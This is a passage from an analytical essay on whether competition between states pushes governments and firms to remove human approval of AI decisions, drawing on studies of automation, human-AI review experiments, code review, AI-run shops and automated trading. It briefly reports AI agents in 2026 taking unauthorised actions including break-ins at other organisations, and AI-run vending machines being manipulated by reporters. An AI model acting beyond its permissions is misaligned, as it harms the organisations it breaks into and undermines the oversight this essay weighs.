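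They add that their account may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, such as the machines that make computer chips. States that have such technology can agree to keep it from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. A country that wants AI because it fears its rivals may then be unable to buy enough of it.

### A shortage of workers

States may also automate because they are running out of workers. In "Demographics and Automation", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared how quickly countries were ageing with how many industrial robots those countries added per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to workers between 21 and 55. Countries that aged faster, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, installed more robots. As factory workers become scarce, their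 wages rise and a robot pays for itself sooner.

Ageing countries also tend to be rich, and rich countries can afford robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore allowed for differences in income, education and industry in 1990. They also used birth rates from 1950 to 1985 to isolate the part of ageing that began long before the robots arrived and so could not have been caused by them. MIT News reports that ageing alone accounts for 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, and other estimates by the two economists range from 40% to 65%.

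South Korea has both an ageing population and a hostile neighbour, so comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of ageing from that of rivalry. Comparing cities within one country avoids this problem. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American metropolitan areas whose populations were ageing faster also invested more in robots. Rivalry between states can't explain the differences between these cities, because they all face the same foreign rivals.

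Both explanations could be right. Milner and Solstad set out to explain why many countries adopt technology quickly in some periods and slowly in others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some places automate more than others in the same period. Rivalry could set the general pace while shortages of workers determine which countries move first. A government's rush to automate may therefore reflect an aging workforce rather than fear of a rival.

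The two motives also affect Calder's law differently. A shipyard that can't find welders has a reason to buy welding robots but no reason to dismiss its managers. If Calder runs short of loan officers too, it may cut back on approvals, most likely starting with those that matter least. A government that fears falling behind Maren might instead cut whichever approvals cause the longest delays, even if those most need a person's judgement.

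### Great powers that didn't adapt

The states with the most to lose from rivalry have often failed to keep up. In *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) studied how great powers coped when the conditions for national success changed, and concluded that failure to adapt seems to be the "default pattern".

Imperial Spain was slow to adjust to a world of science and markets. The Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires didn't modernise as their rivals did. Britain led the first industrial revolution but fell behind when mass production arrived, and the Soviet Union never adapted to an economy based on information. Mazarr and colleagues cite industrial-era Russia and Japan as exceptions, because both saw the danger of being left behind and tried to catch up. Other countries often did well because their size or culture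 happened to suit the new conditions.

Copying Britain was slow even for countries that eventually succeeded. By 1880, Britain's rivals had been able to watch it industrialise for about a century. On an index of industrialisation that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Britain was at 87 in 1880, the United States at 38, Germany at 25 and Japan at 9.

The states that failed also had mixed outcomes. The Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union broke up. Spain and Britain lost their rank but stayed independent, as Calder might if it kept its approval law too long.

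Mazarr and colleagues describe their conclusions as a subjective judgement, and in hindsight historians can nearly always find something that a declining great power should have changed. The cases still make it hard to believe that a strong rival is enough to make a government reform in time.

These failures may also explain why rivalry could spread machines without changing who makes decisions. According to Mazarr and colleagues, great powers fell behind partly because they lacked the right technology, but also because their political and social institutions couldn't change. A government can buy locomotives from abroad without changing its institutions, and Calder's approval law is such an institution.

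### The reasons governments give

Current AI programmes in East Asia seem to be driven more by worker shortages than by rivalry between states. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) compared policy in South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They think these governments mainly want AI to make scarce workers more productive and to move them where they are needed. Immigration could replace some of the workers lost to ageing, but it is politically difficult, and countries will increasingly compete for the same migrants.

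South Korea's 2026 National AI Action Plan sets up regional training centres and retraining programmes, and includes plans to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI. Its stated aim is to use AI widely and help workers adjust.

**Japan** leaves more to companies. In its 2025 AI Basic Plan, it expects AI to change how firms are organised in order to "establish competitive advantage", but firms seek such an advantage over one another, as states do. The plan also calls for education and retraining and makes several ministries responsible for them.

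China's government announced its AI Plus plan in 2024. The plan aims to put AI to work throughout the economy, which fits Ding's view of how states get ahead. The State Council later described a "smart society" in which people and computers would work together. The Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan include an early warning system for AI's effects on employment, which suggests that the leadership doesn't see job losses purely as a gain.

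Taiwan gives its ageing population as a reason for training workers, while Singapore is redesigning jobs task by task. According to Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, none of the five governments aims to give machines the authority to make economic decisions.

But Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang looked at workforce policies, where one would expect worries about workers. Rivals would probably come up more often in plans for chips or weapons. The motives also overlap, because a shrinking workforce weakens a country against its rivals. A government may talk publicly about care homes and factories while also worrying about its neighbours.

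The US government is more open about rivalry. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. But a country can race to build the best AI, or to sell it to the most customers, without racing to let it make decisions.

The United Arab Emirates has the clearest plan to delegate to machines. In April 2026 its government announced that half of its services would run on agentic AI within two years, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The AI is supposed to analyse, decide and act without human intervention. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, call the plan reckless. They expect other governments to feel pressure to follow, because the UAE presents itself as a model for digital government.

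If other governments do follow, it would be an unusual kind of emulation, because they would be copying a state they admire or don't want to look old-fashioned beside, not one that could invade them. They would also start copying before anyone knew whether the plan worked. The plan has been announced but is some way from being a working system, and half of government services could include many routine renewals and very few decisions about money.

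Governments have delegated decisions to machines for reasons that had little to do with rival states. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that wrongly accused about 35,000 families, and an Australian scheme that pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for debts they supposedly owed. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal. Courts ordered Arkansas and Idaho to stop using algorithms that had cut some disabled people's home care by 20–50%. Voters and judges could therefore reverse delegation, at least in systems that dealt with individual citizens and did visible harm.

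### What governments let machines do

Nearly all rich countries now use AI somewhere in government. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives the share of its members that use AI for each kind of work:

| Activity | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 70% | 86% |
| Public services | 67% | 75% |
| Policymaking | 33% | 36% |
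| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 33% |

These figures exclude the United States and Germany, and the 2025 survey covers 2023 and 2024, before most agentic systems existed. They also count a country with one chatbot the same as a country with hundreds of systems. Use is growing quickly in routine work and slowly in policymaking, where mistakes are more serious and people disagree about what counts as a good decision.

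Most generative AI in these governments helps officials write, search and summarise. The OECD describes this as a cautious approach that favours assisting people over fully automating decisions. South Korea has a system that drafts requests for bids on government contracts, which cuts preparation time by 70%. The system doesn't choose who wins the contract.

Brazil's Alice system, which searches public purchases for signs of fraud and error, comes closer to delegation. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth €4.15 billion. The time needed to process an audit fell from 400 days to eight. People still carry out the audits, but they now look at about one purchase in a thousand, and the software plays a large part in choosing which. Calder could keep a human signature on every audit and still depend heavily on software to select the purchases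 for audit.

Some local systems act without any approval. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York that AI adjusts as conditions change. Nobody could approve each change in time, so these systems fit the argument that speed removes people from decisions. But traffic is a local problem that cities would have wanted to solve even without foreign rivals.

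Organisations that use AI agents seem unwilling to let them take irreversible actions without a person's approval. Hickok, Iida and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 developers, companies and public bodies for the OECD paper *Agentic AI in organisations*. None said it had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. They usually limited what an agent could do and required a person to approve steps such as making a payment or deleting data. This resembles a version of Calder's law that covers only irreversible decisions.

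The sample is small and perhaps unusually careful. Hickok and colleagues approached 74 organisations and interviewed 25, nine of them Japanese. Organisations that let their agents act without restrictions may have been less willing to talk about it. The interviews show that many organisations still find human approval worth the delay, but not how common unrestricted agents are elsewhere.

### Plans, pressure and evidence

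Governments plan to go much further than this. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 90% of 350 public-sector organisations planned to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years. "Explore" is a broad term, and Capgemini has an interest in finding demand. The Forum also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that organisations could cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027, often because they hadn't worked out what the projects were for.

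In *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, officials in an OECD working group on agentic AI write that AI is moving from supporting decisions to acting on governments' behalf, and that its abilities are developing faster than the rules for using it safely. They attribute governments' interest in AI to citizens' demand for fast and simple services. If that is the main motive, people tired of waiting for permits could press Calder's government to drop approvals even if Maren didn't exist.

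Workers can also spread AI without a decision from anyone above them. In a 2025 survey that the OECD cites, 40% of companies said they had bought subscriptions to language models, but employees in 90% of firms used their own AI tools for work. Many employees found the tools useful, and neither company strategy nor a government's fear of its rivals explains the difference.

Governments often adopt AI without measuring its effects. Half of the OECD countries say they base adoption decisions on evidence of possible savings or efficiency, but only 28% have measured the effects of even one use. The OECD asks whether expectations and pressure are guiding adoption more than proven value. These findings are consistent with emulation, in which governments copy a practice because others have it, but also with governments following a fashion or believing what vendors told them. It isn't clear from the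 survey which explanation is right.

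## Whether human deciders raise or lower economic performance

A government that has never measured what its AI systems achieve probably doesn't know what its human approvers achieve either. It could find out by estimating how much a reviewer saves by catching errors and how much she loses by overturning correct decisions. She is worth keeping if the net saving exceeds the cost of review and delay.

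Let *p* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each error. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns, *W* the cost of each such mistake, and *R* the cost of review and delay for each decision. The reviewer is worth keeping if

*pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fW* > *R*.

Suppose that software at a bank in Calder gets 2% of its loan decisions wrong, that each error costs $10,000 and that an officer catches 60% of them. She saves the bank 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $120 a decision. She also overturns 1% of the correct decisions at $1,000 each, which costs about $10. Review and delay cost $70. The table shows what happens if better software then cuts the error rate to 0.5%:

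| Case | Errors caught | Wrongly overturned | Review and delay | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate | $120 | −$10 | −$70 | $40 |
| 0.5% error rate | $30 | −$10 | −$70 | −$50 |
| 0.5% error rate, $50,000 lost per error | $150 | −$10 | −$70 | $70 |

With losses of $10,000, the officer stops being worth her cost once the software's error rate falls below about 1.3%. The same is true if the error rate doesn't change but she catches fewer than 40% of the errors, as she might if she has too many files to read. On very large loans, she can remain useful even when the software rarely fails.

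### Experiments on people and machines together

Experiments can measure the benefits in this rule, though they usually leave out the reviewer's pay. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as Calder's loan officers do.

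The differences here are in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scores can be compared. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. So AI helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would usually have been better.

The type of task made a difference. The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two when people chose between set options. It scored 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Approving a loan or picking a supplier is a choice between options, so the 0.27 shortfall applies to most decisions that Calder's law covers.

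Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. People who are worse than the machine can lose a firm money even if they are unpaid, because they overturn too many correct decisions.

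These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since few of them used generative AI. The average loss had also begun to shrink. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

But the loss reappears with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies:

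| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Most of the 420 papers didn't test the AI alone, so the figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments. Excluding eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents carried out the review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the three researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the argument for designing AI to work alongside people, but the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

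An experiment with a more recent model helps explain why people add so little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that tested knowledge, the reading of long documents and the ability to spot deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the people's majority vote was correct on 49.9%. A rule that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was scored 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points higher than the model alone.

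People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual rule couldn't identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

That is a problem for banks that want to send only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the improved loan software, which gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, makes half its errors in the tenth of cases where its confidence is lowest. The error rate in that tenth is 2.5%, and an officer who reads only those files earns the bank about $70 on each. If the software's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate there is still 0.5%, and the officer loses the bank money, as before.

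Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two likeliest answers to the questions it was least sure of. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions, and people didn't get reliably better at catching the model's mistakes, which is an approver's job. The participants weren't specialists, and a loan officer may well catch more errors in loan files than a non-specialist catches in physics questions.

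People improved results in an experiment on ordering stock when they made the final decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed products using real sales data. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A standard formula suggested each order and a language model adjusted it. Without human involvement, the formula and the model scored 0.482 on a scale that rises with profit. The score was 0.534, about 11% higher, when a person made the final decision on every order, and 0.464 when people could only give the model general guidance every four periods.

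People improved the results when they took part directly in the decisions, but not when they guided the model indirectly. For example, they stepped in when a shipment had gone missing and the model had failed to detect it. The experiment covered only three products, and the scores don't include the participants' time. Whether an 11% gain would cover a buyer's salary depends on the size of the business. It would at a department store but not at a kiosk.

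*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why people help in some experiments and not in others. In its model, a person and an AI each have some information, and part of it overlaps. A person who weighed the AI's advice perfectly would always add something. Real people tend to count the overlapping part twice, as if the AI had independently confirmed what they already thought. If they do, the AI does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. When the overlap is large, that level is the person's own ability.

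An officer who reads the same accounts as the software may therefore start making decisions worse fairly soon, while one who also knows that the council is about to close the road outside a bakery could stay useful for much longer. Most experiments give the person and the software the same information, so they may understate what people with local knowledge contribute.

Many experiments also count every error equally, while in an economy a few errors cause most of the losses. Suppose a reviewer's wrong corrections cost a firm an average of $30 a decision, but she also prevents one $1 million loss in every 10,000 decisions. Preventing those losses saves the firm an average of $100 a decision, so she is worth keeping even though she makes its decisions less accurate.

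### When machines produce more than people can review

Many software companies already have a rule like Calder's, so they provide good evidence on approvals in real workplaces. A developer submits a change to the code, called a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. By a more cautious estimate, which removes whatever affected all developers in the same month, AI raised output by about 46%.

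Total output tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented no more often than before but gave about twice as many approvals without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a reviewer with twice the workload probably reads less carefully.

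The company set an output target, its reviewers couldn't keep up, and it later let AI tools review and approve some changes, though it hadn't set out to remove people from decisions. A country could weaken a law like Calder's in the same way, without repealing it, by asking its banks to lend more but giving them no more loan officers.

Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than total output, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. Perhaps the missing reviews had caught few errors, or the automated reviewers caught as many. These measures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that they don't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain over the years.

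Other data suggest that human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a comment.

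AI tools also increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the amount of software they finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who took up AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. With the newest tools, developers saved 180% more sets of changes than they would have otherwise, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

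Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. For two equally important stages, machine-written code *C* and human work *H*, that elasticity gives

output = (½*C*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

Both stages start at 1. If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if *C* rises to 2.8 and people also get through 50% more work, output rises by 80%.

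This resembles the speed-up formula, in which the slow part of a process limits the whole. It shows that human work is valuable, but also how much a company could gain by getting that work done faster. The company could give its reviewers better tools or replace them with machines, and the formula applies equally to both.

Customers also limit how much a company gains from releasing products faster. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though only slightly in some. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen, and a growing share of them find almost no users. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them. Either way, a company that dismissed its reviewers to release apps faster might gain very little.

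### Machines running businesses alone

In some trials, AI systems run a whole business with nobody approving their decisions. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put AI models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Each model chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for every visit to refill a machine. The simulation drew on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Four of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. They attempted impossible actions, bought stock they couldn't sell in time and often failed to learn from their results.

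Maren could already use a program like the one that beat those four models instead of a shopkeeper or a language model. The trial shows that current models still have trouble running a business over many months, but not whether people would have done better, because it had no human players.

Andon Labs, a technology firm, runs similar trials with real customers. Within a year, it went from one vending machine at the AI company Anthropic to AI-run shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters quickly manipulated the AI that ran a vending machine, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

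*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI running a café that ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas knew things that the AI didn't, as Hayek would have expected. But eggs are cheap, so paying a manager to approve every order might cost more than it saves.

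It remains unclear how profitable these businesses are. *On Running a Real Business*, a post apparently written by the AI that runs the San Francisco shop, claims that revenue was growing after 13 days. Even if that is true, many of the customers may have come out of curiosity, and the post itself warns that novelty won't sustain a three-year lease.

Machines have a much better record in narrower decisions. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a test on 6.2 million articles in which a pricing algorithm increased profit by 6% at the online fashion retailer Zalando. The algorithm now makes most of the company's automated pricing decisions for sales campaigns. A wrong price on one pair of shoes costs little, and the company can see the effect on sales and correct the price. Paying someone to approve each price would cost far more than it saved. Opening a warehouse,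 by contrast, is a rare and expensive decision that is hard to reverse.

### Lessons from automated trading

Finance was one of the first industries to let machines make decisions without human approval, and by 2010 computers did most of the trading in American shares. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

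At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 9% on the day. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still disagree about how much that program contributed to this "flash crash". Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing orders he intended to cancel.

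Exchanges had used circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price movement, since the crash of 1987. But the fall in the 2010 flash crash wasn't large enough to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators and exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares, which at first stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pauses had to apply on every exchange, because during the flash crash the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on.

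Circuit breakers, which pause trading, are a compromise between having people approve every trade and having them approve none. Nobody could read each order in time, but a pause lets people find out what is going wrong before it spreads. Circuit breakers hardly disrupt trading on an ordinary day.

Human supervision of a machine isn't enough if the supervisors don't know what to look for. In 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, missed one of its eight servers when installing new software. Before the market opened on 1 August, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, old code on that server sent orders and kept sending them after they had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the firm made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by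 outside investors.

The simple decision rule doesn't account for failures like Knight's because it treats errors as unrelated. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake until someone stops it, while a loan officer usually makes a mistake only once. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a bad update makes every decision wrong, with each one costing $1,000. If managers notice only in the monthly figures, after 20 working days, the bank loses $20 million. If officers check one file in 50 and catch 60% of the errors in those files, they find the first error after about 83 decisions on average. The bank then loses about $83,000, if that one error is enough to reveal the fault.

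At $70 a file, those checks cost $350,000 over 250 working days. They pay for themselves if such a fault would otherwise happen more than about once in 57 years. Even if a bank is right to stop having people approve every loan, it might therefore still be very foolish to have them check none. Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, including break-ins at other organisations, are further evidence that errors can be costly when nobody is watching.

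### When firms gain and their country loses

Knight's owners bore most of its losses, so the firm had a strong incentive to prevent them. Often, though, other people bear part of a firm's losses. If a bank fails because of bad loans, taxpayers may have to rescue it, and if a company releases faulty software, its customers lose time and data.

The loan officer described earlier saves $120 a decision by catching errors. If the bank bears only half the loss from each error, she saves the bank only $60. Dismissing her would save it $70 on review and delay and $10 on correct decisions that she would have overturned, so the bank would gain $20 a decision. Everyone else would lose the other $60. If Maren's banks do this for a million decisions a year, they gain $20 million, and the country as a whole loses $40 million.

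With these numbers, a bank has reason to dismiss the officer if it bears less than about two-thirds of the losses. Competition between banks makes this worse, because a bank that keeps its officer has higher costs than rivals that have dismissed theirs. So even if unreviewed decisions spread rapidly among Maren's firms, that wouldn't show that Maren was getting ahead of Calder.

A bank may also keep a reviewer whom the country would be better off without, if it ignores what delays cost its borrowers. When a bank takes three weeks to approve a loan, much of the cost of the delay falls on the business waiting for the money. Calder's law could also keep such reviewers in place, since it requires approval for every large decision whether or not the approver catches anything.

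A state can narrow the gap by making firms pay for the harm they cause. If Maren's banks had to cover the full loss from each error, they would keep the officer while the software got 2% of decisions wrong and dismiss her once the rate fell to 0.5%. Maren could then leave the choice to its banks and perhaps do better than Calder. But this works only if courts can trace losses to the decisions that caused them and firms can afford to pay.

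Which country bears the losses also affects competition between states. If Maren's software companies sell mostly to Calder and dismiss their reviewers, Calder's customers bear much of the harm. Maren keeps the savings and may gain overall, even though the two countries together are worse off. In this case, competition rewards removing people, at least until Calder's customers stop buying.

Even when a country gains from removing reviewers, the gain may be small. Suppose removing them raises output by 5% in industries that make up a tenth of Maren's economy. National output then rises once, by 0.5%. To grow one percentage point a year faster than Calder, Maren would have to find two new gains of that size every year.

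## Whether involving citizens still strengthens a state

Loan officers and code reviewers are a small part of any population. Maren could dismiss all of them and still draw strength from millions of citizens who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In the past, states needed these contributions to compete, and rulers often had to grant rights in return. If machines can supply the same things, rulers may no longer see a reason to grant those rights.

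### What rulers needed from their people

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states took their modern form largely by preparing for war. Rulers needed men, money and supplies, and their subjects resisted handing them over. Taking everything by force was expensive, so rulers bargained. They gave assemblies a say over taxes, for example, and accepted limits on their own power. Rulers who bargained well could pay for larger armies, and their rivals had to keep up. On this account, competition between states rewarded rulers who involved citizens, even though few wanted to.

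Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, attributes the growth mainly to railways, which could move and feed far more soldiers. Leaders found such armies easier to raise if they gave political rights to the people who served, according to *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars also led to higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded votes in return.

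Industry gave rulers and employers another reason to care about ordinary people. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2021) points out that the first factories mostly needed unskilled workers. Wages were low, social conflict was severe, and at most the better-off men could vote. Assembly lines and electric motors later created demand for workers with more skill. Wages rose, and inequality in the North Atlantic economies fell from a Gini index of about 0.5 in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the mid-twentieth (0 means everyone has the same income). Democracy became secure in all the advanced economies. Businesses gained from a healthy, well-trained workforce, so schools and welfare partly paid for themselves.

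The end of the mass army suggests what happens when rulers lose one of these reasons to involve citizens. Onorato and his co-authors find that precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful in the late twentieth century. Yet the share of countries that were democracies rose from 31.5% in 1960 to 64.1% in 2010, when it should have fallen if rulers had granted votes only to get soldiers. Perhaps rights are hard to take back, or perhaps rulers still needed taxes and skilled workers enough to keep involving citizens. The second explanation is less reassuring, because machines could replace workers as well as soldiers.

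### How much democracy adds to growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on an economy. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. It classifies a country as democratic only if several sources agree, to avoid counting changes that appear in only one index.

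Simply comparing democracies with dictatorships would be misleading, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Comparing a country before and after it democratises is also risky, because countries tend to democratise during economic slumps, and some of the later growth may just be recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries whose output had followed similar paths over the previous four years. They also allowed for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide events in a given year.

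In their main estimate, being a democracy adds 0.787% to output per head each year, and about 96.3% of any existing gain carries over to the next year. The gains accumulate but gradually level off at

0.787% / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%.

Most of this happens within 25 to 30 years. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 35%.

Two other methods gave similar results. One modelled which countries were likely to democratise, and produced a gain of 20–25%. The other relied on democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves. A country that democratises along with its neighbours is less likely to have done so because of its own economic prospects, and such countries gained about 25% in the first 25 years. Democracies also seemed to invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest, though the evidence on these causes is weaker.

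Many earlier studies had found no effect or a negative one. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is partly because those studies ignored the slump before democratisation. But *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022), which uses the same data, also finds a smaller gain, averaging about 10% across 61 countries. Eberhardt let the effect differ from country to country and used 38 countries that never became democracies to estimate what would have happened without democratisation. He also found that the estimate based on regional waves stopped being statistically significant if he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations. His own result remained significant until he had dropped at least a third of them.

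The gain is therefore probably real but may be nearer 10% than 20%. It is also a one-off gain, spread over a few decades. Suppose Calder is a democracy, Maren isn't, and Calder is 20% richer as a result. If machines then let Maren grow one percentage point a year faster than Calder, Maren will catch up in about 18 years, or about ten if the gain is 10%.

The data also end before machines could do much skilled work. Between 2001 and 2022, more democratic countries grew more slowly on average than less democratic ones, although this correlation doesn't show that democracy held them back. These studies measure elections and checks on leaders, so they aren't evidence about laws like Calder's. A democracy can let machines approve every loan, and a dictatorship can educate its people and let them start businesses, as China has done.

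### Why automation might end the advantage

The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, but democracies have become common only in about the past two hundred years. Some ancient Greek cities were roughly democratic for a couple of centuries, and then that trend reversed. So the recent spread of democracy is weak evidence that it will last, especially if the spread depended on conditions that machines will change.

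Von Knebel goes through those conditions and concludes that automation threatens almost all of them:

- *Soldiers.* Governments that fight with drones need fewer recruits, and so have less reason to offer them rights. Cheap drones could also reach ordinary citizens and make them harder to oppress, but criminals and terrorists would get them too.
- *Educated workers.* Countries still compete for AI specialists, but they need only a small number of them. If machines do most skilled work, mass education brings in less revenue.
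- *Innovation.* A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, while other studies found no such link. If machines do the research, any advantage that democracies have may disappear.
- *Success in war.* Democracies have won an unusually large share of their wars. Loyal soldiers and better weapons may explain part of this, and machines could provide both to any government.
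- *Information.* Autocracies have had trouble processing enough information to govern well. Von Knebel considers this the advantage most likely to vanish, because AI could let a central government use far more data.

This review combines other people's research with forecasts, but it doesn't test them or estimate how likely any of these changes is. The last two points seem too pessimistic. Democracies win wars partly because they choose them carefully, since critics can speak up and voters can remove a leader who loses. Drones don't change that, though voters may pay less attention to wars in which none of their own soldiers die. And a dictator with excellent data may still punish anyone who tells him his plan is foolish, including the engineers who maintain his AI.

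The argument about taxes is stronger. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that most modern states look after their people because productive people pay more tax. Such a state has a financial reason to build schools and roads, run fair courts and support new businesses. If AI can do people's jobs, the state can tax AI companies instead, and it loses that reason. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little incentive to pay for the schools.

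A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood shows how far a state's income from work could fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use it to argue for taxing AI. If *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise, the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of output, is

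(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

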